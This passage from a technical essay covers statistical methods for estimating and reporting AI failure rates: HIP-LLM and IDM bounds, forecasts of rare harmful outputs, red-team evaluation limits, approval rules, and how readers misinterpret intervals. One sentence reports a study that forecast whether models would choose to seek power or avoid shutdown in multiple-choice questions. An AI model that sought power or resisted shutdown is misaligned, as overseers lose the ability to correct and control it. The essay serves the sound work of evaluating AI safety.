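Even with the correct weights, the range of medians misses the true rate in all three rows, while both 90% intervals contain it in all three. Like the IDM's expectation bounds, the range of medians shows only how much the choice of prior matters, not the sampling error. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend its lower end as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions. This is risky because the range in the top row is only 0.4 percentage points wide, while sampling error is typically about 1.1 points, so the lower end of the range would be above the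 true success rate in roughly four tests out of ten. The lower end of the 90% interval is a much safer choice.

The set of priors makes little difference here, widening the interval in the top row from 3.7 to 4.1 percentage points. The choice of weights affects the width more. Using the shares in the test gives the narrowest interval, because it puts most weight on the kinds of task with the most cases. An assessor who ignores the operational profile can therefore get a result that looks more precise than one based on the right profile.

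The results with ten times as many cases contain an error. The median of a distribution always lies inside its central 90% interval, but HIP-LLM's medians for the approximate and true usage shares lie entirely outside its 90% intervals. With the true shares, for example, the medians run from 57.8% to 58.0% and the interval from 58.3% to 60.2%. The small-sample results don't have this problem, but they give only one interval for each method and set of weights, and measuring coverage would take many repeated simulations.

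### What the method still assumes

HIP-LLM treats tasks of the same kind as independent, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify by starting a new session for each one. They exclude long conversations and agents with memory, where one mistake can lead to another. To see how much memory might matter, they asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, which by the end contained about 200 kilobytes of earlier conversation. They then assumed that memory would raise the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94% or 94.5%, and the envelopes moved smoothly upward.

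That experiment shows what happens if memory changes the success rate. Dependence also means that the same number of cases provides less information, as with the 90 repeated prompts, so the envelopes should be wider. The experiment doesn't test this effect because it changes only the assumed success rate. As a next step, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose treating a whole conversation as one case and modelling the dependence within it.

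The method also treats different domains, such as coding and law, as independent, so poor results in one don't lower the estimate for the other. This seems doubtful for language models, since a generally weak model is likely to do badly in both. If performance is correlated across domains, errors in their estimates cancel out less than the method assumes, and the overall interval is too narrow. The effect is small when every domain has plenty of test cases, but it could be large for a new domain with only a few. Users can avoid the assumption by grouping related domains under a larger one.

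For a single kind of task with independent cases, HIP-LLM adds little for a tester without prior knowledge, and the IDM is much simpler. HIP-LLM is more useful when a tester has results for several related kinds of task and a reasonable idea of how often users need each. A tester who prefers the IDM can still calculate bounds for each kind of task and average them, weighted by how often users need each. The resulting bounds are wider because results from one kind of task no longer help estimate the failure rates for the others.

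### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

Real use also differs from a test in size, since a developer may test a thousand prompts and then serve millions of users. After 900 cases without a failure, the IDM with s = 1 gives a lower probability of 95% that the next 47 cases will also be free of failures, and the figure falls for any longer run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast behavior across a hundred times as many prompts as they tested, by collecting more than a pass or a fail for each prompt.

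A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts can both get safe answers in a test even if one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and the other 1 in a billion. A tester can estimate this probability by running the prompt many times or, if the behaviour is a specific sentence, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Repeated runs are therefore more useful here than in a simple count of failures, because they show how likely each prompt is to cause a failure.

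The forecast depends on the most dangerous prompts. If each probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, a smaller k means a more dangerous prompt. Jones and colleagues found that the k of the most dangerous prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the most dangerous of 100 prompts has k = 6 (one in a million) and the most dangerous of 1,000 has k = 4 (one in 10,000), the factor is ⅔. The forecast is then k = 2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and k = 1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000. In practice, they fit a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, using a result from extreme value statistics.

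Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another language model wrote the requests in large numbers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. Their forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time. They also forecast, with similar success, whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions.

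A harmful answer can be unlikely for every single prompt but likely across many prompts. If a million users each send a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their own data.

The method can forecast further beyond the test than the IDM because it assumes a shape for the distribution's tail. Ten prompts provide little evidence for that shape, and an unlucky sample can shift the whole forecast. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

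Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make this more plausible, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to each model and that users find new uses for it. If attackers discover a new kind of prompt after release, a forecast based on the old prompts can be wrong by any amount.

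## Do interval reports stop people from claiming too much?

If the grader makes no mistakes and the test cases represent real use, the interval limits what a developer can truthfully claim about the failure rate. The developer may still ignore that limit, and readers may misunderstand it.

### What a clean test supports

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a known harm rate would get a clean result. If it responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts, the size of the StrongREJECT benchmark, will find no harm 73% of the time:

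0.999³¹³ = 0.731

Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. Bringing it below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

Likewise, if a model has no failures on 313 prompts, the IDM with s = 1 gives a lower probability of only 27% that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

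Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The answer depends on how much more likely the result is if the model is acceptably safe than if it isn't. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is a common claim in safety reports. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of a benchmark called AdvBench, the chances of a clean result are:

| Rates compared | At the higher rate | At the lower rate | Ratio |
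|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 14 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 1.03 |

A clean result is strong evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last, where both models would usually pass. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are useful for common harms and that critics who dismiss them altogether go too far. For rare harms, developers need other kinds of evidence.

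According to Kaur, finding no failures in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one when the harm rate in question is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, for example, we would expect about five failures, so finding only one also suggests that the true rate is lower. Both results then support the safer hypothesis, but finding none supports it more strongly.

Better attacks can replace a large number of prompts. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to give equally strong evidence about the rates in the table's second row. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% as illustrations, and measuring the first would require a model that the tester already knows to be unsafe.

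These calculations assume independent trials, and Kaur warns that prompts written from the same template break that assumption. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 2,100 prompts provide about as much information as 620 independent ones. When an expert tries a hundred prompts and bases each on the previous response, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

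### A rule for approving a model

A company could approve a model only if the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below a threshold. For 0 failures in 100 cases and one-sided limits, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Prior strength | Upper limit | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 3% | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 2.95% | refuse | approve | approve |
| s = 2 | 4.6% | refuse | refuse | approve |
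| s = 10 | 14.0% | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Changing s from 1 to 2 reverses the verdict at a threshold of 3%, and so does switching to a two-sided interval, whose upper end is 3.6% with s = 1. Someone who can choose these settings after seeing the result can therefore often get the verdict they want.

The 95% level is also a choice, and Kaur shows how to derive such a level from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose approving an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Approval then makes sense only if the probability that the model is unsafe is at most 1/(L + 1). A 95% limit allows a probability of 5%, which corresponds to L = 19. If L is 100, the probability can be at most about 1%, and with s = 1 and a threshold of 3%, the company would need 152 clean runs instead of 99.

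A strict rule also rejects good models. With s = 1, a threshold of 3% and 100 cases, the rule rejects a model after a single failure, so a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is approved only 61% of the time. With 300 cases, the rule allows up to three failures, and the same model is approved 93% of the time. The rule therefore gives a developer with a good model a reason to test more, which a point estimate of 0% does not.

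### When the answer is "undecided"

Comparing the failure rates of two systems is harder than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. In PresenceBench, Arroyo Gallego and colleagues ran the same four models in several setups. When the models received only the ordinary prompt, 1 of 72 cases fell below the safety standard. When they also received a description of the user's state and instructions for adapting to it, 6 of 72 did. These counts raise the question of whether the extra instructions make the models less safe.

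We can apply the IDM to each setup separately, treating the cases as independent even though the setups share models and scenarios. To get the lowest probability that the instructions raise the failure rate, we count the imaginary observations as passes in the setup with instructions and as failures in the other. To get the highest, we do the reverse.

For s = 1, the bounds also follow from Fisher's exact test. If the seven failures fell at random among the 144 cases, at least six would land in the setup with instructions 5.8% of the time, and all seven would 0.7% of the time. Subtracting each from 100% gives the bounds:

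| Prior strength | Lower probability that the instructions raise the failure rate | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| s = 2 | 86.2% | 99.7% |

If the tester accepts a claim only when its lower probability reaches 95%, the result is undecided. The lower probability that the instructions raise the failure rate is just under 95%, and that of the opposite claim is below 1%. Under every prior in the set, the instructions probably raise the failure rate, but under some priors the probability is less than 95%. An undecided result therefore doesn't mean that the two setups are equally safe. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues, whose 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, similarly claim neither that the instructions reduce safety nor that they improve it.

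The company may still be able to decide whether to use the instructions. With s = 1, the expected failure rate is 8.2% to 9.6% with them and 1.4% to 2.7% without them, so they add 5.5 to 8.2 percentage points. If a failure costs $1,000, they add an expected loss of $55 to $82 per case. The company should keep the instructions if they are worth $100 per case to users and drop them if they are worth $20. If they are worth $70, the test doesn't show which choice is better.

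Comparing rare failure rates requires much larger tests. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than ten times the 299 needed to keep the chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%.

### Do wide bounds excuse inaction?

A single prior always yields a decision unless options tie exactly, but a set of priors may not. Critics could object that this paralyses people or gives them an excuse. A regulator could keep asking for more evidence, and a developer could keep saying that nobody has proved the model unsafe. The problem can get worse with many options. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with eight possible answers in which the bounds rule out none of them.

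One reply is that waiting is also a decision, so people can agree in advance on what to do when the result is undecided. If a model has 0 failures in 100 tests and the threshold is 1%, a regulator who approves models only when the upper limit is below 1% will refuse it, while one who blocks models only when the lower limit is above 1% will let it through. The first rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the second puts it on the regulator. The first makes more sense when failures could be catastrophic.

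Another reply is to add a second rule for choosing among the options that remain. One rule picks the option with the best worst case. Many people seem to do something similar. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts a classic experiment in which people usually valued a bet about an urn with an unknown mix of colours less than the same bet about an urn known to be half red. Another rule minimises regret, the most you could lose compared with the option that would have been best.

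These rules can lead to different decisions. In the earlier example of 3 failures in 90, the expected loss from an unchecked answer was $33 to $44. Suppose a check costs $40. Under the worst-case rule, the check is worth paying for, because the expected loss without it could be as high as $44. Under the regret rule, it is better to skip the check, because paying for it could waste $7 if the expected loss is $33, while skipping it could cost only $4 more than paying if the expected loss is $44.

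For a choice like this one, minimising regret amounts to using the midpoint of the bounds. With s = 1 the midpoint is (x + ½)/(n + 1), the posterior mean from Jeffreys' prior, so the regret rule gives the same result as one of the single priors that the tester couldn't defend. Starting from the bounds still helps, because the company can see that a different attitude to risk would reverse the answer.

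The objection that intervals paralyze decisions is strongest when s is large or the test is tiny. With s = 1 and 100 cases, the bounds on the expected failure rate are about one percentage point apart, so they leave few practical decisions unsettled.

### How people read ranges

The best-known experiment on confidence intervals found that trained researchers misread them. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, surveyed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. Each read that a professor had found a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and marked six statements about it as true or false. All six were false, but first-year students and researchers both accepted about 3.5 on average. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six.

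Of the researchers, 59% agreed that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Misreading a confidence interval this way matters less than usual for failure rates, because a reader with a weak prior can correctly interpret a Clopper–Pearson interval as a probability statement.

Many people also take a 95% interval as a forecast of repeat results, which is wrong under any interpretation. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. They describe researchers who expected about 95% of future sample means to fall inside the first study's interval, when the correct figure is about 83%. A developer who makes this mistake will be too surprised when a second test gives a worse result.

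The review also covers disputes, including objections to the design of Hoekstra and colleagues' questionnaire. But later studies with the same questions also found widespread errors. In a Chinese sample of 1,479 people, more than 90% accepted at least one of the false statements.

There is some evidence that intervals reduce overclaiming. In Australian studies covered by Lytsy and colleagues, students read results that were not statistically significant. 39% of students concluded that there was "no effect" when the results were presented as significance tests, compared with 13% when they were presented as confidence intervals. Treating "no failures found" as "no failures possible" is a similar mistake, so intervals may help there too.

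The benefit can disappear if readers treat the interval as a yes-or-no test. In another study, 330 published researchers compared two results that were consistent with each other, although only one was statistically significant. Among those who saw confidence intervals, 95% of those who didn't mention significance correctly judged the results to be similar, compared with only 40% of those who did mention it. A threshold rule for approving models encourages the same yes-or-no reading.

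Lytsy and colleagues left out studies of lay readers, who may not know which values in a range are most likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that people imagine very different distributions inside the same range. People were more likely to picture something like a bell curve if they were more numerate or if they also saw a best estimate. Simple graphs reduced the disagreement. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found instead that highly numerate people tended to imagine a flat distribution, although their estimates were more accurate overall.

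Neither a flat distribution nor a bell curve fits a test with no failures. After 0 failures in 100, the two-sided interval runs from 0% to 3.6%. Someone who pictures either shape over that interval will put half the probability above the midpoint of 1.8%, but the IDM's posteriors for s = 1 put at most 16% there.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two further studies that readers' motives also affect which values in a range they think are more likely. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. If a report gives a failure rate of 0% to 3.6%, a supporter of the developer could focus on the 0% and a critic on the 3.6%, so the report should explain which values are more plausible.

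The evidence suggests that developers would lose little trust by reporting uncertainty as a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 when it stood alone, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with a sentence saying that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The small drop for the range was not statistically significant. In the last experiment, on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made readers see it as slightly more uncertain but didn't measurably reduce their trust.

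*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw the range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

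The second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues was less encouraging. It used ranges of three widths, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest, and the width had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. If readers of safety reports react the same way, they will notice that a failure rate has an interval but not how wide it is, so a rate from 100 test cases will seem about as reliable as one from 10,000. However, the participants had no context for judging the widths. A safety report can supply some, for example by giving an upper limit of 3% as "up to 30 failures per 1,000 requests".

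Most of these experiments used a single range around an estimate, while the IDM gives the outer bounds of a set of distributions. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, came closer to that by showing people several forecasts of the same event, either as separate curves or as an outline marking only the outer bounds. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people gave more weight to the worst one than to the best in both formats. When most of the curves clustered near one bound, some people discounted the outlier. An outline hides such clusters, which suits the IDM because the model doesn't treat any prior in the set as more credible than another.

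Ranges may also make readers rely less on the surrounding text. *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* describes three studies with mock intelligence reports, in which the narrative appeared to influence people's judgements less when the probability was given as a range. In one of the studies, though, people found a range more useful than a single number when the probability was high but less useful when it was low. Failure rates are usually low, so readers may prefer a single number, which leaves out the uncertainty.

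None of these experiments tested IDM bounds or intervals around the results of AI evaluations. Research on AI has instead studied the confidence scores that accompany a system's individual judgements, as in *Learning to Trust* (2026). *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which such scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

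### Ways around the interval

A developer can mislead readers without misstating any number, most simply by quoting only the lower end of the interval. "The results are consistent with a failure rate of zero" is as true after one clean case as after 10,000. Including the upper limit, as in "consistent with any rate from 0% to 3%", makes the results much harder to present as proof of safety.

Choosing which tests to publish is harder to detect. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of 100 cases each, on different sets of prompts, and the model's true failure rate is 3%. A test with no failures gives an upper limit of 2.95%, just below the true rate, and the chance that at least one of the ten tests has no failures is 39%. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, each of the ten limits would need an error rate of 0.5%, which raises the upper limit for a test with no failures to 5.2%. The IDM doesn't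 make this correction because it uses only the counts that the tester enters.

Leaderboards have the same problem, since the top score is partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much this inflates published scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the 80% intervals for the two leading systems' ranks both run from first to sixth place. In the PresenceBench comparison, the difference between 6 and 1 failures had a p-value of 0.116 on its own, but 0.579 after Arroyo Gallego and colleagues corrected for their other safety comparisons.

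A developer can also choose what to count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users need that figure because they receive responses. The rate per response was between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts led to one harmful response, and 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful.

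Finally, a summary can leave out the interval. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists among its own risks showing scores without uncertainty and losing the uncertainty when combining detailed measurements into grades. If a summary gives a "pass" to every model that had no failures, readers can't distinguish 0 failures in 100 tests from 0 in 10,000, although the upper limits on the failure rate are 2.95% and 0.03%.

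Keeping the interval in the summary doesn't help much if the interval covers only one source of error. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, therefore asks evaluators to state which sources of uncertainty they considered, such as sampling and grader variability, and which they left out.

Kaur proposes that developers register the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before testing, and that independent bodies assess whether the design can support the intended claim. If a developer has registered ten tests and publishes one, readers can ask for the other nine. At present, readers often lack even basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and cases.
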